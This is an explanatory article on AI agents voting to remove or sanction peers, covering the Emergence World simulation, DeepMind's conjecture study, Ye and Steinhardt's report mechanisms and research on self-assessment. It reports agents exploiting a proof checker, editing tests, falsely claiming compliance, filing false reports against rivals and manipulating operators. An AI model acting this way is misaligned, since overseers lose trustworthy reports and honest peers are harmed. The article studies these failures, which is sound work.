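# Self-assessment and conflicts of interest when AI agents decide whether to remove or sanction one of their own

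## What a removal vote among AI agents involves

A group of AI agents can vote to expel a member. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can act over many steps. Developers have started to let groups of agents govern themselves in simulated towns and experimental research teams, where members can report, penalise and remove one another. The voters often have a stake in the outcome, because they may include the agent facing removal, its allies, its rivals and other copies of the same model.

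In 2026 Mira, one of ten agents in a simulation called Emergence World, voted for its own removal. Emergence AI, the company that built the simulation to observe agents over weeks rather than hours, describes Mira's vote as decisive. Little about the episode is public, but the rules behind it are much better documented, and they contain most of the problems that arise when agents judge one of their own.

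### The rules of Emergence World

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe a town of more than forty locations where ten agents hold jobs, keep diaries, earn a currency and make laws. The agents can act only by calling tools. There are over 120 of these, and many work in only one place. An agent must be at the town hall to draft a proposal or vote on one, and at the police station to file a complaint. The software rejects calls made from the wrong place. The team ran five copies of the town for fifteen days each. In four of them, all ten agents ran on the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, the mixed world, the ten agents were divided among all four models. The agents' names and roles were the same in every copy, so each world had an agent named Mira.

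A proposal needs 70% approval, but Akkil and colleagues describe the electorate in two ways. Their description of the platform limits the vote to eligible agents present at the town hall, without defining "eligible". The constitution that every world started with requires "for" votes from at least 70% of all agents. Under it, the proposer counts as a vote in favour, and a proposal fails once it can no longer reach 70%. With five of the ten agents at the hall, four could delete a member under the platform description, while the constitution would require seven. Proposals in the Claude world passed with six votes plus the proposer's own, which fits the constitution. It is unclear whether dead agents still count towards "all agents", which matters in a town that loses most of its population.

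The constitution sets no minimum number of voters for a vote to count (a quorum), but a threshold based on the total number of agents has much the same effect.

The Town Hall Administrator, a language model that the ten residents cannot see, carries out the result of a vote. It checks each proposal for clarity and duplication, and when one passes, it can amend the constitution, register a new tool, or create or remove an agent. It never acts on its own initiative. Akkil and colleagues count deleting an agent among the irreversible changes a vote can cause.

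### What is known about Mira's removal

Emergence AI's web account of its *Emergence World* study covers the case in two sentences. Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal after "a breakdown in governance and relationship stability", and in its diary called the act "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The research paper does not describe the vote.

Sources disagree about which world the case happened in. The trade publication Verdict, relaying the company's statement, places it in the mixed world, while a newsletter by aigovernancelead, in *Emergence World*, places it in the Gemini world. The paper's population figures support the mixed world. The Gemini world started and finished with ten agents, and no world ever gained a new one, so no agent can have been deleted there. The mixed world finished with three. Its Mira ran on Gemini 3 Flash, which probably explains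 the confusion. However, the company ran each configuration several times and published figures from one representative run, so the episode could come from a different run.

Verdict adds that Mira also voted to remove its partner, after both had turned to arson. aigovernancelead identifies the partner as Flora, which matches the company's name for the episode, the "Mira-Flora Case". The conduct is also consistent with the mixed world, where Akkil and colleagues attribute 102 of the ten agents' 237 violent acts, thefts and arsons to Mira and 114 to Flora. It is unknown whether the group removed Flora.

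None of these accounts names the agent that proposed Mira's removal, gives the tally or lists the agents that could vote. The paper and the company's web account also don't mention an "Agent Removal Act", so there is no basis for saying that the agents first passed a general law on removal, or for naming its author. Mira was presumably voting on another agent's motion, because the company describes Mira as casting a vote and the constitution counts the proposer's vote automatically. This is a guess from a single sentence, which the company may have worded loosely.

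The vote and proposal records would settle this. Akkil and colleagues list them among the materials they release, but an unofficial copy of the GitHub page for Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, saved in June 2026, still marked the tool-call data as "coming soon".

Mira's motive is also unclear. According to Yeni Şafak's *Grok AI society collapsed in four days in Emergence AI experiment*, the agent had concluded that it was a source of instability, while aigovernancelead writes of remorse. The diary line fits both readings, but Mira may also have wanted a dramatic exit, which would suit its role about as well as remorse would. Mira was a "behavior analyst", prompted to run social experiments, spread strategic information and try to model agent behaviour well enough to engineer specific outcomes. Emergence AI reports that Mira also tested whether its billboard posts could manipulate the human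 operators. Controlled experiments on agents voting for their own removal are a better guide to causes than one diary.

### The steps of a removal decision

A removal decision starts with an accusation, followed by a finding of fact, a choice of who can vote, a vote, a threshold, a penalty and an appeal. Groups can merge or skip some of these steps. Emergence World has detailed rules for voting but almost none for establishing facts or handling appeals.

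The subject agent is the agent whose removal or sanction the group is deciding. It may not have been accused of anything, since groups also remove members for other reasons. An accusation against an agent that has broken no rule is a false report. In Emergence World, any agent can file a complaint at the police station, but Akkil and colleagues describe no official with a duty to investigate it, and a proposal at the town hall needs no prior complaint. Every agent also has an "Influence" score to maintain, and the prompt lists getting proposals accepted at the town hall as a way to raise it. An agent that proposes a removal therefore gains when the removal passes, whether or not the accusation is true.

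Finding the facts means establishing what the subject agent did before deciding how to respond. The platform logs every action, but the rules did not require voters to consult the log. The researchers' audit shows why checking it can matter. In the Gemini world, one agent filed a complaint claiming that Spark, another resident, had never attempted theft, and the log refuted it. An automated classifier made the opposite error, flagging a complaint about theft and arson as fabricated when the log confirmed it. The paper's own totals are not entirely consistent either, with 28 arsons by Flora in one place and 56 in another, and agents voting from memory and hearsay are unlikely to be more accurate.

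As the constitution of Emergence World is worded, the agent facing removal can vote on its own case. The constitution also makes voting a duty and silence a violation, so an agent cannot recuse itself, or stand aside from a decision in which it has a stake, without breaking the town's law. Because the threshold counts all agents, abstaining would also have the same effect as voting against removal.

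Agents can vote in only one building. If an agent sets a building on fire, it burns for four hours and nobody can enter it, so an agent could halt the vote on its own removal by burning the place where the vote is held. aigovernancelead reports that Mira and Flora burned the town hall, but not that they did it to stop a vote.

After the votes are counted, the threshold determines the result. A vote is decisive if the result would have been different without it. If Mira's removal passed with exactly the number of votes it needed, Mira's vote was decisive, but so was every other vote in favour. The company may simply mean that Mira's vote came last.

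A sanction is any penalty that the group imposes on a member, and removal is the heaviest. Removal covers exclusion, suspension and deletion, which differ considerably in how reversible they are. Agents in the Claude world adopted a lighter sanction on the first day, an "inaction tax" that took credits from stagnant members. However, the administrator's listed powers include removing an agent but not suspending one.

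An appeal lets someone reopen the decision, ideally before the penalty becomes permanent. Akkil and colleagues describe no appeal. The nearest substitute would be a new proposal to create the agent again, but that might not have worked in the mixed world. Its survivors passed a proposal to add a member named Lux and wrote it a welcome letter. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. If the group had recreated a deleted agent, the new version would have been responsible for the old one's acts, because under the constitution accountability persists across versions and forks unless the agents agree to revoke it.

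### Removal for misconduct and removal for lack of resources

A group may remove a member because it broke a rule or because resources are short, and the two decisions need different evidence. Removal for misconduct depends on what the agent did, so it can defend itself by showing that it didn't break the rule. That defence doesn't help when resources are short, because the group is choosing which member it can best do without. The voters' interests also differ. If members share a fixed budget, every agent that stays gains from a removal, so every voter has a stake in the outcome.

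In Emergence World, an agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies when it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. An agent can therefore die without the others deciding to remove it. Emergence AI reports that all ten agents in the GPT-5-mini world died within seven days because they didn't do what they needed to survive. For the mixed world, neither the company nor the paper separates deaths by vote from deaths by energy loss, so the seven deaths there do not show that seven agents were voted out.

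Economic rules can turn poor output into an offence. The town's constitution treats stagnation as a breach of the social contract and takes away unproductive agents' influence over resources. Taxing such agents also brings them closer to running out of energy. Stansberry Research's *The AI Experiment That Ended With Death*, an investor newsletter, reports that a policy change on the fourth day of the mixed world left three agents without energy, and that Mira then called the deaths a "successful purge". If that is right, the group removed three members without a removal vote. The newsletter is a weak source, though, because it says each of the four models drove two agents, when Gemini and Grok each drove three.

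### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a stake in the outcome that could bias a decider's judgement. The conflict exists even if the stake has no effect, so nobody has to prove bias to establish one.

An agent that votes on its own case has a conflict of interest, because it must rely on self-assessment, its judgement of its own conduct or output. It can be too harsh on itself as well as too lenient, though leniency is the more obvious worry. Mira voted for its own removal, but it still had a conflict because it had no independent standpoint from which to judge whether removal was warranted.

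An agent can also have a conflict of interest when it votes on an ally. If Verdict's account is correct, Mira had this conflict when it voted on its partner. Loyalty would normally favor acquittal, but partners in the same misconduct may have reasons to want each other gone, or to leave together. It is less clear whether sharing a model creates a similar tie. If it does, the tie would exist even between agents that weren't allies in four of the five worlds, where every voter ran on the same model as every possible subject.

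A decider has a conflict against a rival when it stands to gain from the rival's loss or wants to retaliate for past harm. Kade, an agent running on Claude in the mixed world, is a possible example. Akkil and colleagues recount that Flora burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, after which Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Kade's counterpart in the all-Claude world had committed no violations in 1,826 actions. In a vote on Flora, Kade would have known a lot about the offences but would have been poorly placed to judge them impartially. Small groups constantly face this problem because the agents that know most about an offence are often its victims.

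### Two senses of legitimacy

A decision is normatively legitimate if the body that made it had the right to impose it, and descriptively legitimate if those it binds accept it. A decision can be legitimate in only one of these senses, because agents may reject a fair tribunal's ruling or accept the ruling of a captured one. A judging body is captured when a coalition controls it and uses it for its own ends.

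Mira's removal has about as much descriptive legitimacy as a removal can have, because Mira voted for it. Even that acceptance is hard to interpret, since language models can be very agreeable voters. In the Claude world, 98% of votes were in favour. Acceptance also doesn't make the removal normatively legitimate. To judge that, we would need to know whether anyone established the charges, whether the electorate was the right one and whether Mira could have contested the result, and the public record doesn't cover any of these. The source of the group's authority is also a problem, because none of the agents had agreed to the constitution, including the rule that let seven of them delete an eighth. Every town began with the same constitution, which was supplied with the simulation, though the agents could amend it afterwards.

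## Accusations and false accusations

A case against an agent usually begins with an accusation from another agent, often a victim or a rival. If anyone can make an accusation, some agents will report rivals that have done nothing wrong, but a group that accepted accusations only from agents with no stake in the outcome would lose most of its witnesses.

The harm a false report causes depends on how others respond to it. In one 2026 experiment, agents made accurate accusations and nobody acted on them. In another, a single report was enough to remove an agent, and some agents used reports to get rid of honest competitors.

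### Accusations that nobody acted on

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind posted a case study of 100 agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core prompts, which presented them as peers at a scientific conference. They could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library, where the platform stored every proof that its automatic checker accepted. The prompt forbade cheating and warned that cheats would get no credit.

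An agent called prover-theta found a fault in the checker 57 minutes into the run, when the group had genuinely solved 37 problems. Its fake proofs went into the library, other agents copied the method, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. According to the researchers' figures, reported by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, 9% of the agents exploited the fault without hesitation, and another 5% held back but then joined in. Another 24% refused to cheat and took some action against it. The remaining 62% never noticed, partly because it was over so quickly. Some may also have left the checking to others, which *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies as diffusion of responsibility.

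The agents that objected did so in different ways. Prover-beta audited the library, told three peers that the proofs were fake, filed reports demanding disqualifications and refused to prove anything more until the organisers fixed the problem. Prover-rho confirmed the fault in its own test file, declined to exploit it, warned everyone on the public board and quit. Prover-phi asked the organisers to strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. Nobody had asked any of them to police the group, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

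None of this stopped the cheating. The agents complained through a feedback channel that they thought reached the organisers, but the researchers read it only after the run. The agents also could not dispute a proof, delete it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. A boycott only left more problems for the cheats. The researchers call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", which seems fair, although a warning can sometimes help even when no authority acts on it. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes an experiment with coding agents in which warnings from rule-abiding agents limited the spread of rule-breaking.

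The objectors had a conflict of interest too. The platform locked each problem to the first agent whose proof passed, so every fake proof took a problem away from the honest agents, and reopening the pool would have given them another chance at it. Two agents that had cheated, prover-zeta and prover-iota, also sent the organisers descriptions of the fault and suggested fixes. The complaints were accurate, though, and an accuser's stake matters less when others can check the evidence, as anyone could here by reading the library.

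The case study provides little evidence about false accusations, because an agent gained nothing by making one. DeepMind has since tested agents that could expel each other, in a December 2026 study of juries covered by EconoTimes in *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026). However, the most detailed evidence on dishonest accusers comes from the University of California, Berkeley.

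### False reports against competitors

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) placed agents in three competitive environments for up to fifteen rounds each. In the marketing environment, every agent advertises a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they like best. In the chatbot environment, agents meet in pairs and answer the same request, and a panel of five simulated users picks the winner. In the fishing environment, agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish. Each agent can take up to 100 fish a round, and the remaining stock regrows, but if the stock falls below 100, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more. The marketing and chatbot groups have 16 to 64 agents, and the fishing groups have 4 to 20. All agents must follow written rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code of conduct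 for fisheries.

Any agent can report any other by naming it and giving a reason. Agents read in their prompt that reporting is every agent's responsibility and that a report may get its target banned. A banned agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. There is no hearing, and the other agents see a list of banned members but not who accused them. The software discards any report an agent files against itself.

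Half the agents in each group are bad, and Ye and Steinhardt created them in two ways. They trained some on bad advice and insecure code, because earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. They trained the good agents in those groups the same way on sound advice and secure code. They gave the other bad agents hostile prompts. The mildest told the agent to win at all costs without mentioning reports, a stronger one hinted that the enforcement system could eliminate competitors, and the most explicit one told the agent to use reports to eliminate them.

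Ye and Steinhardt began with the simplest rule, under which any report removes its target. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the agents trained on harmful material filed a far higher proportion of false reports than good agents did, although nothing in their training had to do with reporting. Some explained their reasons, including a marketing agent that decided to report a rival with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Good agents never reasoned like this. As a result, the groups lost good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In rare cases, bad agents also threatened to report competitors, or asked others to report a third agent for them.

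The same kind of agent behaved differently in the fishery, where its reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest. Honest and dishonest rivals both take votes from a marketing agent, so it has little reason to distinguish between them. In a fishery, an agent that overfishes threatens everyone's income, so even a selfish agent has good reason to report the real offender.

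This is plausible but probably incomplete, because a false report can benefit the accuser in the fishery as well. Under the study's growth formula, the lake regrows by at most 225 fish a round. Twenty agents sharing that sustainably would get about 11 each, and ten would get about 22, so the remaining agents gain from any removal, whether or not it was deserved. Evidence is also easier to get in the fishery. Every fishing agent sees what the others caught in the previous round, whereas a marketing agent sees only between 4 and 16 of the top posts. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the accuser's incentives from the effect of the offence's visibility.

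In the fishery, agents given the mildest hostile prompt filed false reports far more often than the trained agents did, and removals emptied the groups within three rounds. In the other two environments, the same prompt raised false reporting only modestly, and agents needed a hint about eliminating competitors to match the trained agents' rate.

The main pattern held when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with a different base model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the marketing environment, increasing the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led bad agents to file more false reports. Adding competitors made no clear difference.

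The counts of false reports are probably somewhat too high. A report counted as false if another language model, GPT-5-mini, had not flagged the target for breaking a rule. When Ye and Steinhardt compared GPT-5-mini's judgements with those of a more expensive model, the two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, and most of the disagreements were violations that GPT-5-mini had missed. The more expensive model found violations by 13% of the agents GPT-5-mini had cleared in the marketing environment, 28% in the chatbot environment and 37% in the fishery. These missed violations are unlikely to explain the gap between good and bad agents, since GPT-5-mini judged the targets of both.

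### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms for deciding what happens after a report. In the baseline, which they call Naive, any report removes its target.

Under Checked, a small language model acting as verifier reads the target's actions from the last three rounds and the accuser's stated reason. It then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the platform removes the target only if the score is 1. This filters out many false reports, but the platform still has to check each one, and an accuser whose report fails can try again in the next round.

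Backfire adds a penalty for accusers. If the verifier rejects a report, the platform removes the agent that filed it. This rule quickly removes agents that lie constantly, but it also removes an honest agent that makes one mistake or has an accurate report wrongly rejected.

RepVote instead gives each accuser a reputation based on its record:

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the verifier has upheld, and f is the number it has rejected. The constants α and β set the starting point. With α = 2 and β = 1, a new agent starts at 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one.

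Each report adds the accuser's reputation to a suspicion score for the target. When the score reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the case. The score then returns to zero, and the reputation of every agent that contributed to it goes up or down. A new agent has enough reputation to trigger a check alone, but an agent with a worse record needs support from others. Reputation only determines whether an accusation gets a check, and the verifier decides whether to remove the target.

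The weakness of RepVote is that an accuser can offset false reports with valid ones. If a third of its reports are false, its reputation settles at 2/3, just enough to keep triggering checks alone. One remedy is to make a false report count k times as much as a valid one:

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × f)

Ye and Steinhardt use k = 3, which lowers the proportion of false reports an agent can sustain from one in three to one in seven. They treat this version as a step in the argument and not as one of the five mechanisms. EscRepVote goes further by making each false report cost more than the one before. The first counts k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times and so on:

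reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Suppose an agent has filed one valid report and two false ones. The top of the fraction is 2 + 1 = 3 in all three versions. Under RepVote, the bottom is 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6, so the agent's reputation is 0.50. With the fixed penalty, the two false reports count as six, so the bottom is 10 and the reputation is 0.30. Under EscRepVote, they count as three and six, so the bottom is 13 and the reputation is 0.23. To get back to 2/3, the agent would need three more valid reports under RepVote, 11 with the fixed penalty and 17 under EscRepVote.

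The difference grows with the number of reports. If an agent files 300 reports and wants to stay at 2/3 or above throughout, it can include 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 with the fixed penalty and only 9 under EscRepVote. It would do best to file all its valid reports first, to build up a good record before filing the false ones.

EscRepVote also penalizes honest agents heavily over a long period, because their mistakes count against them permanently. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the reputation of any agent with a steady rate of false reports, however low, eventually falls to zero. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time would have a reputation of about 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.54 after 200. At that point it could no longer trigger a check alone, despite having made 190 accurate accusations. A fifteen-round experiment is too short to show much of this effect. A permanent group would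 need some way for old errors to expire.

The escalation in EscRepVote applies only to an accuser's credibility, unlike penalties that rise in steps for repeat offenders. EscRepVote never removes an agent for filing a false report.

### How the mechanisms performed

Ye and Steinhardt tested every mechanism in twelve settings, one for each combination of the three environments and four kinds of bad agent. They tracked the share of rule-breakers and the share of compliant agents each mechanism had removed over the rounds, and turned the comparison into a single score. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The table gives averages over eight runs, with the best result in each setting in bold.

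| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Trained on harmful material | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing | Told to win at all costs | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Given a hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
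| Chatbot | Trained on harmful material | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbot | Told to win at all costs | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot | Given a hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Trained on harmful material | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
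| Fishery | Given a hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Naive, which believes every accusation, scored below 1 in five settings, meaning that removing members at random would have worked better there. Ye and Steinhardt count checking reports (Checked) as better than Naive in all twelve settings, although both scores round to 0.92 in one of them.

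Backfire performed best in more settings than any other mechanism, always against agents whose prompts hinted at abuse or ordered it. Those agents file so many false reports that they soon get themselves removed. When bad agents lied less often, the penalty fell more heavily on honest accusers. Backfire did worse than Naive in two settings, and its score of 0.72 against trained chatbot agents is the lowest in the table.

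EscRepVote came first or second in eleven of the twelve settings and never scored below 1.77. That makes it the safest choice for a group that doesn't know what kind of dishonest accuser to expect, which is Ye and Steinhardt's main argument for it. It also needed less verification than Checked in eight settings, because the verifier could ignore agents with bad records. But against marketing agents explicitly instructed to abuse reports, it needed 71% more.

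Small differences in the table probably mean little. In a separate test of the penalty factor, Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote again with the same k = 3, using four runs per setting instead of eight. It scored 3.40 against trained marketing agents, compared with 2.76 in the table, and 3.13 against chatbot agents told to win at all costs, compared with 3.93. These differences are larger than many of the gaps between mechanisms. The evidence for choosing k = 3 is also modest, since it did best in six of the nine settings in that test and larger values did best in the other three, with no obvious pattern.

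### One verifier, two kinds of agent

Every mechanism except Naive relies on the same verifier, Qwen3-0.6B. Ye and Steinhardt chose this very small model because it takes little compute to run. They didn't try a stronger one, so the ranking of the mechanisms might depend on its mistakes. Backfire would probably gain most from a better verifier, since fewer honest accusers would lose their places over accurate reports. Reputation might then matter less, except as a way to reduce the number of checks.

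The verifier's evidence also includes the accuser's reason for the report, which a capable accuser could use to mislead the verifier or slip it instructions. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that an attacker could target the verifier directly, but did not test this. If such an attack worked, a reputation system would make the problem worse, because each successful lie would count as a valid report and improve the liar's standing.

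Another simplification is that half the agents are good and half are bad. In a group with only a few bad agents, honest mistakes would make up more of the rejected reports, and Backfire would look worse. Real agents may not fit either category. Kade, the Emergence World agent that lost its home to arson and then stole from the arsonist, might report most offences accurately but lie about the arsonist.

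Reputation systems are poorly suited to this kind of accuser because they average over all of an agent's reports. Under EscRepVote, an agent with six valid reports can file a false one against a rival and still have a reputation of 2/3. The formula reflects how often the agent has been right but not what it stands to gain from a particular case, so a group would have to check for conflicts of interest separately, for example by asking whether the accuser competes with the target or has a grudge against it.

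Ye and Steinhardt also count a removal as correct if the agent broke any rule at any point in the run, whether or not it did what the accuser alleged. An agent that exaggerated in one advertisement could be removed over an invented charge of fraud, and the removal would count as correct.

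## When an agent judges its own conduct

In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, the verifier ruled on each accusation without asking the accused agent what it had done. A group could instead ask the agent to report whether it broke a rule, to give a score for its own work alongside its peers' scores, or to rule on the charge.

An agent that reports on its own conduct may know things other agents don't, such as which instructions it read and what it was trying to do. But it may hide a breach to avoid a penalty or to look as if it finished the job properly. An agent that scores its own work knows where it took shortcuts, but it may favour a style it recognises or miss the kinds of mistake it tends to make. An agent that rules on a charge against itself has the same knowledge and weaknesses, and must also decide whether circumstances excuse what it did.

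### Reporting a breach

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as sending a payment that lacked a signature. It tested 12 open models on 97 scenarios and identified violations from tool logs and the server's state, ignoring what the agents wrote. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then classified the agents' final reports after 178 violations.

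In 60 of the 178 reports, the agent falsely stated that it had complied. In 49 it described the action without calling it a violation, and in two it left the action out. It disclosed the violation in the other 67, but also justified it in 43 of those. In 87 of 98 violations of a rule found in an internal document, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it, so ignorance of the rules explains little of this behavior. One agent published a status update to 6,412 email subscribers without the required sign-off, then reported that the update was still a draft.

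All 178 violations came from agents told to keep going until the task was done. The same models had stopped before breaking the rule when given the same tasks without those instructions. Agents that break rules for other reasons might be more or less candid about it.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) found a similar gap in programming. They wrote 20 small tasks with five tests each, one of which contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. Seven models made 840 attempts and cheated in 467, by editing the tests or by writing a solution to fit the faulty one. The agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 454 of those cases, but explained it clearly in only 142 of the final reports.

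The models differed widely. Kimi K3 explained the conflict in 70 of the 83 cases in which it cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in 120 cases and explained it in none. Two Claude models never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 attempts. A group therefore can't trust every agent's word equally, and would need to know how honestly each model has reported in the past.

Agents are much worse at describing their general tendencies than their past actions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) between models' direct predictions of their own behaviour and what they did. The models also understated how often they would do something harmful. Ozer and Nti saw an extreme case in GPT-5.6 Sol, which rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas but then cheated in 103 of 120 programming attempts. An agent's promise not to reoffend is therefore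 weak evidence that it won't, even if it described the offence accurately.

Agents can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits that nobody had trained into it, including self-promotion and inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5% of them. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since ordinary models invent citations too, but the difference between the models suggests some agents confess more readily than others.

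### Training agents to admit misconduct

An agent has less reason to hide a breach if it isn't penalized for admitting it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a confession after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats therefore receives more reward if it admits cheating than if it denies it.

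In one example, a user asked for sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence to make it look as if it had complied, then acknowledged in its confession that it hadn't.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this rate over all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model broke instructions half the time, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations. OpenAI attributes almost all these failures to confess to confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

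OpenAI also trained a model with a grader that was easy to fool. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is easier than inventing a consistent story that will pass inspection. That matters because the training doesn't require anyone to know whether the model broke a rule.

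A removal hearing would reverse the incentive that makes confession training work. During training, a model isn't penalized for what it confesses, but an agent that confesses to its group may be removed. If developers then kept training the agents that remained, they could end up rewarding agents for not confessing. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, and a group shouldn't assume that agents trained this way would remain as candid when they could be removed.

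*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the main model works, so training the persona can't change how the model normally behaves. The paper also describes earlier work in which models that had learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions later admitted hidden objectives in adversarial tests. This suggests that training models to admit one kind of problem can lead them to admit others.

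### Scoring one's own work

Research on self-scoring began with the simpler question of whether language models prefer their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models judge news summaries. They found that GPT-4 could recognise its own output, and that models better at recognising their own summaries tended to favour them more. Self-recognition became the usual explanation for self-preference.

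Self-bias is hard to measure because a model may prefer its own work when that work is better. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore counts self-bias only when a model scores its own output above output from others that a reliable independent judge rates as equally good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent "gold" score from the score the model gives itself.

Even these corrections leave a problem, because a model that got a question wrong is often bad at judging answers to it. It may choose its own wrong answer through confusion, and might have chosen anyone's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by replacing the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model:

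bias = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

The model compares its own answer and another model's answer with the same better answer, and the bias is the average difference in their chances of winning over many questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers a 65.4% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 42.1%. Only the difference of 23.3 percentage points counts as self-preference.

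Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier sets of experiments with this control, and it removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In the news-summary experiments the effect reversed, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and a model from the same company is not an ideal judge. Some bias remained in other experiments, particularly in larger models. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19.3 points, compared with 2.8 for the 3B version.

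Some models underrate their own work. In *UDA* (2025), models' ratings of their own answers on one benchmark ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them. An agent that underrates itself could be removed while another that did the same work but rated itself higher is kept.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models choose story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model chose 20 elements, 30 times, and then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7. When the models didn't know who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality and for how harshly each model scored. Two models gave almost everything similar scores, but there was still no overall self-preference when the researchers excluded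 those two, or when they kept all ten and allowed the size of the bias to vary between models.

The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the average score by about 0.4 points compared with the "other" label, whoever had made the selection, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. Hiding names could therefore help when agents score one another's work, but it can't help much when an agent decides its own case, because the agent knows whose case it is.

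### Ruling on a charge against oneself

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on code and on computer tasks such as handling email. The models took an action and then rated how correct or risky it was. In some runs, the model rated the action in the same conversation, directly after taking it. In others, it rated the same action in a new conversation, where the action was presented as something a user had submitted.

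Models were more lenient when the action was part of their own conversation. In one test, they rated software patches that either passed or failed a set of checks. In a new conversation, a model had a 99% chance of rating a random passing patch above a random failing one. This fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in its next turn and 89% when it did so in the same turn. Ratings rose most for the failing patches. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Letting a model reason more didn't reliably help.

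Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. Chae and colleagues did find an effect, but at 0.4 points on a seven-point scale it was not much larger. Both results are consistent with labels having a small effect and the model's own conversation having a larger one. An agent with a long memory of its work is in the worst position to judge it, although Khullar and colleagues did not test very long runs.

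A ruling also involves deciding who or what was to blame. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) created 200 transcripts of failures with no clear cause, such as a timeout that might be the fault of the server or of the agent's settings. Six models read each transcript twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, and each time had to blame either the agent or its circumstances.

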